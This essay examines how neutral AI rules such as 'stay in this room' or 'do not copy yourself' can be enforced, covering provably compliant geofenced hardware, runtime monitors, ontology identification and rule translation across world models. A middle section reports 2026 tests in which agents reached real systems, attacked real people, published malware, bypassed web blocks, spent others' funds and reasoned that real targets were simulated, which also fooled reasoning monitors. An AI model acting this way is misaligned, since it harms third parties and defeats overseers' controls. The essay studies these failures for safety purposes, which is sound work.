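Objects are harder to deal with. Suppose the robot pushes a trolley through the door and stays behind. The trolley's position is not part of the robot's state. The designer could easily add it, but first has to decide whether the trolley should be allowed to leave. Pushing a bin into the corridor may be part of a cleaning robot's job, but if the room is a quarantine ward, a trolley in the corridor could be as bad as the robot itself being there. The designer can't tell from the word "stay" which case the rule's author had in mind.

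The robot could also send a message telling a second robot in the corridor to act there on its behalf, while its own coordinates all stay within their limits. For most AI systems this is a bigger gap in the rule than the arm or the trolley, because nearly everything they do in the world begins as a message to someone or something else.

Suppose the room is on a ship and the designer defines its walls by satellite coordinates. If the ship is moving at 10 m/s, the room travels its own length of 6 m in 0.6 s. A robot that sits still on the cabin floor soon breaks the rule, and it can obey only by leaving the ship. Coordinates fixed to the hull solve the problem. Almost anyone who heard "stay in this room" on a ship would assume the room moves with the ship without noticing that they had made a choice, but the designer has to make that choice deliberately before writing the coordinates.

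### Building the boundary into hardware

A geofenced chip applies the room rule to the hardware an AI system runs on. The chip computes only inside an approved area, whatever program is loaded. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a way to build such devices.

They call the general idea *provably compliant hardware*. A secure part of the device checks each action against a formal specification before the action can happen. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a graphics processor that refuses to run any program that lacks a proof that it meets the processor's specification. The check can be much simpler than the program. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but a verifier of about 300 lines can check any proof in MetaMath, one of the standard proof systems. So an untrusted AI system can write the proof, provided it doesn't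 help write the verifier.

The whole specification for a geofence might be that the processor runs only while a signed position reading lies inside a stored boundary. This is the best case for low-level rules, because the check works the same way whether the AI system is brilliant, deceptive or badly trained, and the system doesn't need to know what the boundary is for. Tegmark and Omohundro compare such limits to laws of physics, since software can't run if the hardware doesn't execute it.

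Tegmark and Omohundro also list rogue self-replication among the things such physical requirements could prevent. The draft copying rule could not affect machines outside its list. If every sufficiently powerful chip ran only approved programs, stolen weights would be useless. This works only if all manufacturers adopt the requirement, because a geofence on one company's chips does not stop a copy from running on an ordinary chip in another building. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global industry standard.

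The proof also has to start from what the chip can sense. If an attacker feeds it a false position signal, the chip may run in the wrong country while still satisfying its specification. This resembles the robot's 0.1 m position error, except that the attacker chooses the size of the error. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, acceleration and electromagnetic fields that would detect tampering and erase the device's cryptographic keys. They admit that an attacker could trigger these defences deliberately to disable the hardware, and they leave provably valid sensors as a research problem.

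A boundary on a map is easy to write and audit, but people still write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep it that way, with AI systems helping to find omissions. They acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is complex and recommend starting with simpler requirements, such as making it impossible to enter a computer without valid credentials.

### How much a formal guarantee is worth

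Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to machines in the physical world. In his example, engineers obtained a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. He also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the machine in the proof.

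In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes four levels: the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Someone has to close the gap between each level and the next. He works on rigorous methods himself, maintaining a tool that about a million developers use to test programs against stated properties. But he thinks even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to show anything useful about its weights.

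*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that point about weights but answers that the proposal never needed such proofs, because the guarantee concerns a model of the surroundings. That model can be inexact as long as its errors fall on the safe side, which engineers call a *sound overapproximation*. The room example already does this by assuming only that the robot is within 0.1 m of where it seems to be and that the brakes deliver *at least* 2 m/s². Dickson's objection that complete data about starting conditions is needed is much weaker here, because a range is enough.

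But a range can be wrong too. If someone spills oil and braking falls to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 1 m to stop instead of 0.25 m. If it starts to brake when it seems to be 0.45 m from the open doorway, it could end up 0.75 m down the corridor. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false. The published reply recommends a runtime monitor, which compares the robot's behavior with the model's predictions and hands control to a cautious backup when the two diverge. The monitor would detect the weak braking caused by the oil, but if the robot first braked on oil at the doorway, that could be too late to keep it in the room.

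Commenting on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This seems too harsh, because the guarantee is conditional and monitoring checks whether the conditions hold. He has a better case against the word "guarantee"; someone who buys a robot "guaranteed" to stay in the room probably doesn't expect an exception for oil. Another commenter, who works on the approach, also thinks the name is a misnomer, since in practice the approach adds layers of protection that each have holes.

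The reply also describes a design that makes the verifier's job smaller. The verifier checks only that, a couple of steps from now, a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety, and switches to the backup if not. Nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe over a long period. The braking function h does much the same for the robot, since it is positive exactly when braking now would still be enough.

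Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Their argument is fair for a finite machine that somebody has described completely. For a room, the lack of a proof may only mean that the description is incomplete. If the world model doesn't record whether the door is locked, nobody can prove from it that the robot will stay inside, even if the door is locked.

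*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes to the other extreme and doubts that anyone could prove a real general AI system safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that such a proof would stop holding whenever physicists revised the physics it relied on. That worry is reasonable for a superintelligence that searches for new physical effects, but it matters much less for braking distances. The published reply excludes such superintelligences from its scope.

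A dispute about machines that make DNA helps clarify where the two sides disagree. Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to want a machine that proves each sequence safe for humans, which he thinks would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they meant hardware that makes only the sequences on a list chosen by a biosafety board. The 2023 paper does use the phrase "provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds had some reason for his reading. In Omohundro's version, experts make every judgement about harm when they compile the list, and the hardware has a neutral rule it can follow exactly. The room rule divides the work in the same way, but a floor plan is far easier to get right than a list of harmless DNA.

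Both sides accept that formal methods suit closed, well-understood settings. The reply lists electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates and chatbots as a poor fit, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed settings when someone questions feasibility, but about near-future general AI when they explain why the work matters. The robot in its room is a closed setting, while an AI agent with a browser and a command line is much more like the general AI case.

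### The room of a software agent

An agent that works on computers has no position in metres, so its "room" is its authorised scope: the machines it may touch, the accounts and data it may use, and the people it may contact. Engineers can write part of this scope as a list of network addresses and have a firewall enforce it, much as the filter enforces h. The rest usually exists only in the agent's instructions or in the unstated assumptions of the person who wrote them.

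In 2026, developers and evaluators reported many cases of agents leaving their scope during tests. An agent can do this in two ways. It may *misread* the boundary, believing that its action is inside when it is outside, or *disregard* the boundary, recognising that the action is outside and taking it anyway. A clearer rule should help with misreading but does little for disregard, since the agent already has the information that the clearer rule would add.

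Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which its Claude models got into real outside systems. Each model was asked to retrieve secret information from a machine in a fictional scenario and told that there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar exercise in which AISI had opened the connection on purpose so that agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In both sets of tests the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says was intentional. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente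 cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian press account of OpenAI's reports, adds four cases from June 2026. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) draws on the reasoning that AISI published.

| Agent and source | Boundary the testers intended | What the agent apparently took it to be |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | A simulated network with no internet | A simulated internet, by its own account |
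| Internal research model (Anthropic) | The same | A replica of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake |
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | A fictional company's systems | Also a real company with the same name |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | A simulated network with no internet | Unclear, as Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Mythos 5 (AISI, iTnews) | A simulated network, with the internet for fetching tools | A probably real website whose developers belonged to the exercise |
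| GPT-5.6 family model (Financiarul) | Funds that the testers supplied | Any funds it could reach with details it found in public |
| Another OpenAI agent (Financiarul) | No web access | The same, since it knew of the ban |

The right-hand column mostly lists what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which is weak evidence of what drove them. In July, Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that account and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

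### Telling a misread boundary from a disregarded one

A better test is to change the evidence about the boundary and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. An agent that has misread the boundary should stop once the evidence makes it clear, whereas one that is disregarding it should carry on. Anthropic did this by editing what its models had seen and rerunning them from points partway through the original transcripts.

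Opus 4.7 fits the first description fairly well. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network and the names matched. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It was still careless, since it almost never questioned the assumption on its own.

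The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided, against most of the evidence, that it was inside a complete replica. It later recognised its mistake and stopped at once, which looks like an honest misreading. But stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

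Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated while it published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what it did, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Several times it had written that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, which suggests that its plan depended little on which was true.

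In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task. These instances were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could tell real from simulated when it had no attack to continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whichever way allowed it to continue the task. This doesn't fit neatly into either category. The agent does state a false belief about the boundary, but the belief seems to follow from what it was already doing, so a more precise definition of "simulated" would probably not have helped.

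AISI's own case at first looked more doubtful. AISI was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its actions were affecting real people (technical report, quoted in Willison 2026). At one point the model reasoned that the website was "genuinely real" (iTnews), yet it seems to have treated the site's developers as part of the exercise. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe the challenge could not be solved within its intended limits. But AISI saw unsanctioned actions even in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

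Follow-up work in October strengthened the case for disregard over confusion. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. It also wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. An agent that was merely confused should make some errors in the other direction.

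Anthropic ran its own replays of the AISI case. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). All four faced the same situation, so an unclear boundary can't explain the difference. The figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would reach that point, and a model that picks up a transcript midway inherits whatever plan the transcript contains. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found it very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had started.

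The clearest case of an agent disregarding a rule comes from OpenAI. Financiarul reports that the agent knew it was not allowed to use the web and used outside services to do what its environment blocked. It kept developing this workaround after it had found another way to answer, and even after the task was over, so necessity can't fully explain its behavior. In another case, an agent was blocked while looking for hospital data on a government website and kept trying until it found a way past the block. It questioned the ethics of this in its notes at several stages but did not stop.

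The agent that spent someone else's cryptocurrency is harder to classify. It considered whether it had permission and decided that it did because the details were public. It then added that someone would probably steal the money anyway and that the owner might have abandoned it. An agent that sincerely believed it had permission would hardly need these extra excuses. But this interpretation rests on a press summary of one run, without edited replays like Anthropic's.

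### Boundaries that nobody wrote down

In several of these tests, the testers left the intended boundary out of the instructions. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were in scope or where the model could look for the secret. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone because, it explains, such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The testers gave a short rule and relied on the model to have learned enough about people to fill in the rest. A human security tester who could reach a stranger's computer would know to ask before breaking into it.

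The Associated Press timeline includes a milder example. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, it filled in a form saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam. Filling in a web form is ordinary, and it isn't obvious that any list of permitted actions would have excluded it. It was wrong here because a real investigator might have read the message.

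Three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 that treat such events as a separate class, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The practices define a "control incident" as significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without instruction from an operator or attacker. The article notes that permission to use a tool doesn't cover every use of it, so an agent may be allowed to inspect a project's code but not to contact its maintainers. However, someone has to specify the limits before anyone can record a breach.

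Technical controls can enforce some of this. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That boundary would have held even if the agent misread it, ignored it or didn't know about it. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning is less dependable. Anthropic found that its new monitors of this type would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them, like the model, to conclude that nothing was real.

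AISI could not cut off its agents' network connection because they needed to fetch tools. It is now adding more precise network controls, and says that containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. A list of allowed addresses would not be enough, since an agent can use a website that hosts useful code to contact the people who write it. A filter that allowed downloads from such a site but blocked posting would have stopped the attempt on the project's maintainer, whatever the agent believed about him. It would also stop a coding agent whose job is to submit fixes. For that agent, somebody has to specify which projects it may contribute to and what it may say to the people who run them.

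## Finding the rule's terms in a learned world model

The engineer who fenced in the wheeled robot also chose its coordinates, and so knew where the model stored the walls. When a model instead learns from camera images or network logs, training gives it thousands of internal numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one represents. The model may accurately predict how the view will change when the robot rolls through the door, yet contain no single number for "in this room". Before anyone can check the rule against such a model, someone has to find what in the model corresponds to the room, if anything does.

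### The pointers problem

In the best-known account of this difficulty, *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person probably won't notice it in the pictures and will rank that world about as high as a similar one without it. Any mass graves that do appear will mostly be in pictures of news broadcasts, so the system may learn that people dislike *news* of mass graves. The person actually objects to the killing, which is a latent variable in their own model of the world, meaning that they infer it rather than observe it directly and can be wrong about it.

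The copying rule could fail in the same way. If engineers train a system by penalizing every plan whose logs show a copy, they may teach it to keep copies out of the logs.

Wentworth gives three reasons why a latent variable is hard to hand over to an AI system. One is that the variable may have no counterpart in the system's model, or even in the world. His example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, but the same problem can arise with scientific quantities. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers took a model that predicted planetary orbits very accurately and fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on the planet. A model that had organised its predictions around Newton's laws should have learned this easily, but the force law the researchers recovered from its outputs was nonsense. An engineer who wanted to enforce the rule "keep the force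 below this limit" would probably have found nothing in that model that represented force.

The person may also never have worked out the variable's value. People evaluate their models of the world lazily, calculating a part only when a question calls for it. Someone who forbids an AI system to copy itself cares about copies on servers they have never heard of, but they can't tell an engineer whether such a copy exists.

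Finally, the data may not be enough to tell apart cases that the rule treats differently. Two hotel rooms with the same furniture look identical to a robot's camera, and an encrypted file may look the same whether it holds the system's weights or random numbers. The rule still depends on which room the robot is in and what the file holds.

To put this formally, let H be the set of states of the world that the rule's author can distinguish, and Z the set of states in the AI system's world model. The rule is a predicate g that assigns 1 to each state in H where the rule holds and 0 to every other state. But the system makes its predictions in Z, where g doesn't apply. It needs a translation τ from Z to H, and the set R in the guarantee becomes

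R = {z in Z : g(τ(z)) = 1}.

All three difficulties concern τ. If the author's variable has no counterpart, τ is undefined for some or all states. If the author never worked out the variable's value, there is no list of right answers to fit τ to. If the data don't determine the variable's value, τ can at best return a probability distribution over H.

Wentworth's original problem has the same τ, but in place of g it has a function u that scores how good each state in H is. Although u may contain all of somebody's moral convictions and g records only whether a robot is behind a wall, the system needs a translation for either. As Wentworth writes, "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult, it's the 'pointers' part". Removing the evaluative words from a rule therefore doesn't remove the pointers problem.

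The room rule does make the problem smaller. It depends on one distinction, so τ only has to get that distinction right, even if it gets everything else wrong. A score for whole worlds may depend on thousands of variables, and τ has to get all of them right.

### What a neutral rule leaves out

Abram Demski, another alignment theorist, thought readers were conflating several problems, and in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) he separates five. He wrote about systems that learn human values, but he also says that approaches that avoid modelling humans deserve more attention. The right-hand column applies his list to the copying rule.

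| Sub-problem | For human values | For "do not copy yourself" |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't evaluate a whole world | People can't inspect every disk |
| Compressed pointer | Values are too long to write down, so a short description has to lead the system to them | The rule is short, but "copy" still has to lead to the right things |
| Identifiability | Many sets of values fit the same behaviour | People state the rule, though many definitions of "copy" fit the same examples |
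| Ontology mismatch | The system's model may lack the things people value | The system's model may lack copies |
| Manipulation | The system may change what people want | The system may talk somebody into approving a copy |

The neutral rule helps most with identifiability, because nobody has to infer from an author's behaviour whether they dislike copying. It helps least with ontology mismatch, which Demski takes to be Wentworth's main subject.

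Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden thing that causes symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI system models each symptom and each link between them, but has no variable for depression. It might understand the condition better than any doctor and still have nothing in its model to attach the instruction "reduce depression" to. It shouldn't respond by convincing people that depression is cured, or by adopting their cruder model, which would lead it to give patients poor treatment.

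He suggests defining success from the point of view of the people who want help. They need good reason to believe that the system's estimate of depression tracks the *true* value, as represented in their own model. It isn't enough for the system to match their estimate, because it could do that by fooling them. They can still trust the system's estimate more than their own, much as they might trust an eminent psychiatrist's. Rooms and copies are easier cases, because most people already trust a laser scanner over their own eyes on whether a wheel has crossed a threshold, and there is no comparable instrument for depression.

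Some readers of Wentworth's post raised a more basic objection. A very capable AI system will surely understand English, they argued, so people can find the right variable in its model just by describing it. Similarly, a person could talk with an alien until they agreed completely on what human happiness is. The alien might still not care about it, but making it care is a separate problem from pointing to the concept. On this view, the ghost example makes the pointers problem look deeper than it is, because the AI system will already have a counterpart for most human concepts.

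The reply in that exchange was that a world model can contain a counterpart to a human concept without anyone knowing where it is. To train or check the system, people need a specification that picks out only the intended concept, and a system may use a familiar word for something slightly different. For example, its concept of a fusion power plant might leave out the safety features that a human engineer would assume.

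The objection is strongest for neutral rules that people enforce from outside the system. If a filter checks each command, the system's goals don't have to refer to rooms. The system only has to contain information about them, which the engineer has to extract. That removes the problem of motivation but leaves the practical problem of training a reporter whose answers follow the model's internal state rather than what people expect to hear.

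### Too many translations

An engineer might try to find τ by collecting many states of the model, labelling each "in the room" or "outside", and training a second network to predict the labels. A powerful enough network will probably predict them correctly, but that may be very little evidence that the engineer has found τ.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study a stricter test than this. Researchers often argue that a network carries out a particular algorithm if they can match parts of its internal state to the algorithm's variables. To check the match, they run the network on two inputs, move the part that supposedly stores one variable from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network passes this test for any algorithm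 if the matching can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, untrained language models with random weights scored 100% on the test for an algorithm that identifies which person in a sentence receives something.

Philosophers have drawn the same conclusion from this theorem. If nothing constrains the mapping, "every neural network implements every algorithm" (*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025)). An engineer with a flexible enough τ could therefore find a representation of a room in a model that has none.

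The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which are weighted sums of the model's internal numbers. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the trivial result, but there is growing evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. They know of no principled way to balance the map's simplicity against its accuracy. More encouragingly, they find that the map needed for a perfect score gets simpler as a language model trains, so the map's complexity may help show whether the model contains the concept.

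The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar worry about human languages. A linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past can't tell whether the word means a rabbit or an attached part of a rabbit, because the two always appear together. Likewise, "in this room" and "where the room's camera can see" may agree in every training example and differ only when the robot hides behind a cupboard. More examples of the same sort won't distinguish them, so the engineer has to think of the cupboard case and include it.

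### The diamond maximiser

Words like "room" are loose, but the same problems arise with exactly defined terms, such as "diamond" in Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a long wiki entry on the case, also removes most other complications by assuming that the agent has unlimited computing power, a processor separate from the world it acts on, and no rivals like itself. Even then, the designers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, and if they do, they may still not know how the agent's model represents them.

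AIXI is the standard theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its sense inputs and rewards, and relies most on those that have predicted well so far. If AIXI has a webcam, its designers know that part of each program's output is a prediction of the webcam's next bits, but they know nothing about what goes on inside the program. One program might simulate atoms. Another might simulate a civilisation whose members have some reason to predict the bits, and the closest thing to a diamond in that program could be a thought in a simulated mind. No general procedure can count the diamonds in both programs. If the designers asked for pictures of diamonds instead, AIXI could supply them by taking over its webcam.

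The entry next considers AIXI-atomic, a version limited to programs that simulate universes of classical, indivisible atoms. These programs represent each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The designers can therefore ground the word "diamond" perfectly within this model by writing a function that counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6.

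Then the agent runs experiments whose results depend on nuclear physics. None of its hypotheses contain nuclei, because the designers excluded those that did. The simplest atomic universe that fits the results contains an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the webcam. AIXI-atomic now tries to maximise the diamond in the universe *outside* this imaginary computer. It isn't obvious what that would lead it to do in the real world, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

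A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would count those instead. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*. Even this easy-looking case requires a choice. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but its two extra neutrons make it heavier. The atomic model treated both as type 6, so the old definition doesn't settle whether to define carbon by proton count, which includes carbon-14, or by mass, which excludes it.

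Like carbon-14, a case can arise for the room rule that its original terms don't settle. Suppose a robot's first model is a flat floor plan, and an update makes it three-dimensional. The space above the ceiling tiles has the same two coordinates as the floor below, so the old rule doesn't settle whether a robot that climbs up there is in the room. Somebody has to decide, and whether they can do so without considering the rule's purpose is a question that arises for unforeseen cases in general.

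This can happen without new physics. According to Arbital, a system is likely to find a more efficient way to *represent* diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they are made of. Ordinary retraining could change the representation. The entry suggests several repairs, such as limiting the agent to causal models in which designers can search for "the cause of these pictures of diamonds". The agent could also ask its programmers whenever it is unsure, but it would then have to identify them in its world model, just as it has to identify diamonds.

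A commenter on the entry thinks the difficulty comes from the choice of example. "Diamond" is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, and the commenter says everyone agrees that this won't work for harder concepts, such as "programmer". Whatever process first taught a system what a programmer is could, on this view, teach it again under the new physics. This is a good point about concepts that a system learns from experience, and chemists could still identify diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus. But it holds only if the teaching process is still running when the model changes, or if somebody notices that it needs to run again.

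### Carrying a rule from one model to another

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a formula for utility rebinding for very small models, so the claim in Arbital's entry that nobody had even a candidate formula is slightly too strong.

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has a utility function U on the states of its old model, O₀, and now believes a new model, O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, so that the agent can score a new state by translating it and then applying U. The map may be uncertain. For instance, it may send one new state to either of two old states, each with probability one half. If you replace U with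 the predicate g, the same method carries a rule from the old model to the new one, and φ is the translation τ.

To choose φ, he also introduces a map ψ in the other direction and asks that each model should be able to stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting in the new model directly. The two models should also agree about the sensors. The procedure picks the φ and ψ that minimise

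Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the tables.

His test case is an agent in a corridor with four positions that wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five positions. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor almost exactly to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position between the two old middle ones, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

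An even smaller example shows what the method does to the room rule. The old model has two states, *room* and *corridor*. The command "out" puts the robot in the corridor, "in" puts it in the room, and a floor sensor reads carpet in the room and tile in the corridor. The new model adds a third state, *doorway*, between the other two, and each command now moves the robot one step. The formula matches room to room and corridor to corridor. What it does with the doorway depends on the sensor:

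| Floor sensor in the doorway | Where φ sends the doorway | Does "stay in this room" hold there? |
|---|---|---|
| Always carpet | Room | Yes |
| Carpet half the time, tile half the time | Half room, half corridor | With probability 0.5 |
| Always tile | Corridor | No |

Whether the robot may stand in the doorway depends on the floor covering. This might be fine for a cleaning robot, but if the rule was meant to keep the doorway clear in case of fire, the method gives the wrong answer when the threshold is carpeted. It can't take the rule's purpose into account, because de Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models. The person who wrote the rule still has an opinion about the doorway, and the method can't use it, even though excluding values may seem like an advantage for a neutral rule.

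In a short critique, Colthurst (2013) says he thinks agents will seldom need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with instructions for converting the old velocities. This is true of theories that people write down, but much less true of a neural network that engineers retrain from scratch.

His bigger objection is that U(φ(x)) may be the wrong function even when φ is right. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with ten positions, then discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones. The translated utility rises in steps, so the agent gains nothing by moving within a step. One commenter on the critique notes that an uncertain φ could smooth out the steps. The objection largely doesn't apply to yes-or-no rules, which have a step anyway, but that step may be in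 the wrong place. For example, if the old model used whole metres and put a wall at 6 m that is really at 5.6 m, applying the old rule in a finer model may let the robot go 0.4 m too far.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. A reviewer of Wentworth's post sketches an alternative that avoids searching for φ. The designers fix one loose model that contains the terms they care about, and the agent may only consider hypotheses that come with a map ι back to that model. The map would then specify which states of each new model count as being in the room. The fixed model has to be loose enough for the truth to fit into it. Otherwise the agent, like AIXI-atomic, would explain evidence of nuclei by assuming a computer that doesn't exist.

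### When a prohibition has nothing left to forbid

Suppose a security model lists every program on a network and marks some as copies of the AI system. The rule is that no marked program may exist outside the approved machines. After an update, the model predicts the network's behaviour from traffic and power use, and no longer marks copies. The rule is now vacuously true in every state, because there are no marked programs. The verifier can therefore prove, correctly, that the rule will hold with probability 1 under any plan, including one that sends the weights to a server abroad.

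When an agent's goal no longer refers to anything in its world model, people usually notice the failure. Arbital's entry observes that giving zero probability to all universes made of quarks has exactly the same effect on behaviour as giving all of them the same score. An agent that scores every real outcome the same has no reason to make diamonds, and its owners will see that it isn't making any. But if a rule against self-copying fails in this way, the owners already expect to see no copies, so the system appears to comply perfectly until the first copy appears. LessWrong's wiki entry *ontological crisis* warns that such changes in an agent's world model "could go undetected until they go wrong", and this seems to be the normal case for prohibitions.

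The argument depends on how the author words the rule, though. "The robot is in the room" requires a room with the robot in it. If the model no longer represents rooms, this is false everywhere, so the filter rejects every command and the robot stops, which someone will notice. "The robot is not outside the room" means the same thing to a person, but if the model has no variable for being outside, it is true everywhere, so the filter rejects nothing. "Stay in this room" can be written either way, so its author can choose the version whose failure stops the robot. "Do not copy yourself" is naturally a statement that something doesn't exist, and it is harder to rephrase as a statement that something does.

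It is sometimes correct for a rule to be vacuously satisfied. A system told not to disturb any ghosts obeys the rule whatever it does, and this does no harm if there are no ghosts. But copies can still exist after the model stops representing them, and the system can't tell the two cases apart using only the new model.

A trained detector takes in the model's internal numbers and always returns a probability. It doesn't list objects, so it can't fail in exactly this way. But suppose one plan in a thousand in its training data leads to a copy, and the model's numbers carry no information about copying. The detector can then do no better than answer 0.001 for every plan. If the filter blocks plans above 0.01, every plan passes, including those that lead to a copy. The detector is still right 99.9% of the time because violations are rare, so its high accuracy doesn't show that the model's numbers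 carry information about copying.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must not get hotter than 72°C, which is about as free of values as a rule can be. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and thermal images together. In each model they then trained a filter to lift the pan in time, using correct labels from the thermal camera in both cases. Over 20 trials, the filter with thermal images always lifted the pan, while the one with only colour images failed to prevent overheating 85% of the time.

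Accuracy, the usual measure, would have given little warning that the colour images were inadequate. A simple detector using only those images judged correctly whether the wax was too hot in 87% of cases. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe cases, was only 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much information the images contain about the safety label. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimate 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for thermal ones.

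The colour-only model did not always treat the rule as satisfied. When Kim and colleagues had it predict what would happen next, it raised false alarms in about 15% of all cases and missed violations in 2%. Only about 10% of the cases were violations, so it still missed nearly a fifth of them. In one example, it predicted that *lifting* the pan would overheat the wax. The model was poor at predicting which actions affect the temperature, and this may explain why the filter left the pan where it was. The experiment is good evidence that a rule can fail when its variable is missing from the model, but not that the model will always fail by predicting "safe" in every case.

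The second task shows the difference between recognising a violation and predicting one. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that might hold rice, and the rule was not to spill any. The colour camera could detect a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake once. A verifier works on predicted states, so it needs a model that can predict violations. Similarly, a system that can recognise its own weights on a disk may still fail to predict that the script it is writing will put them there.

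De Blanc's method does not protect against a missing variable, because φ must map every new state to some mixture of old ones and can never return "no match". If the old model had only *copy on disk* and *no copy*, and the new one adds *another company has distilled the system*, φ will probably map the new state to *no copy* based on the disk scanner's readings. Demski, by contrast, would rather the system fail gracefully than use the best available translation when no good one exists.

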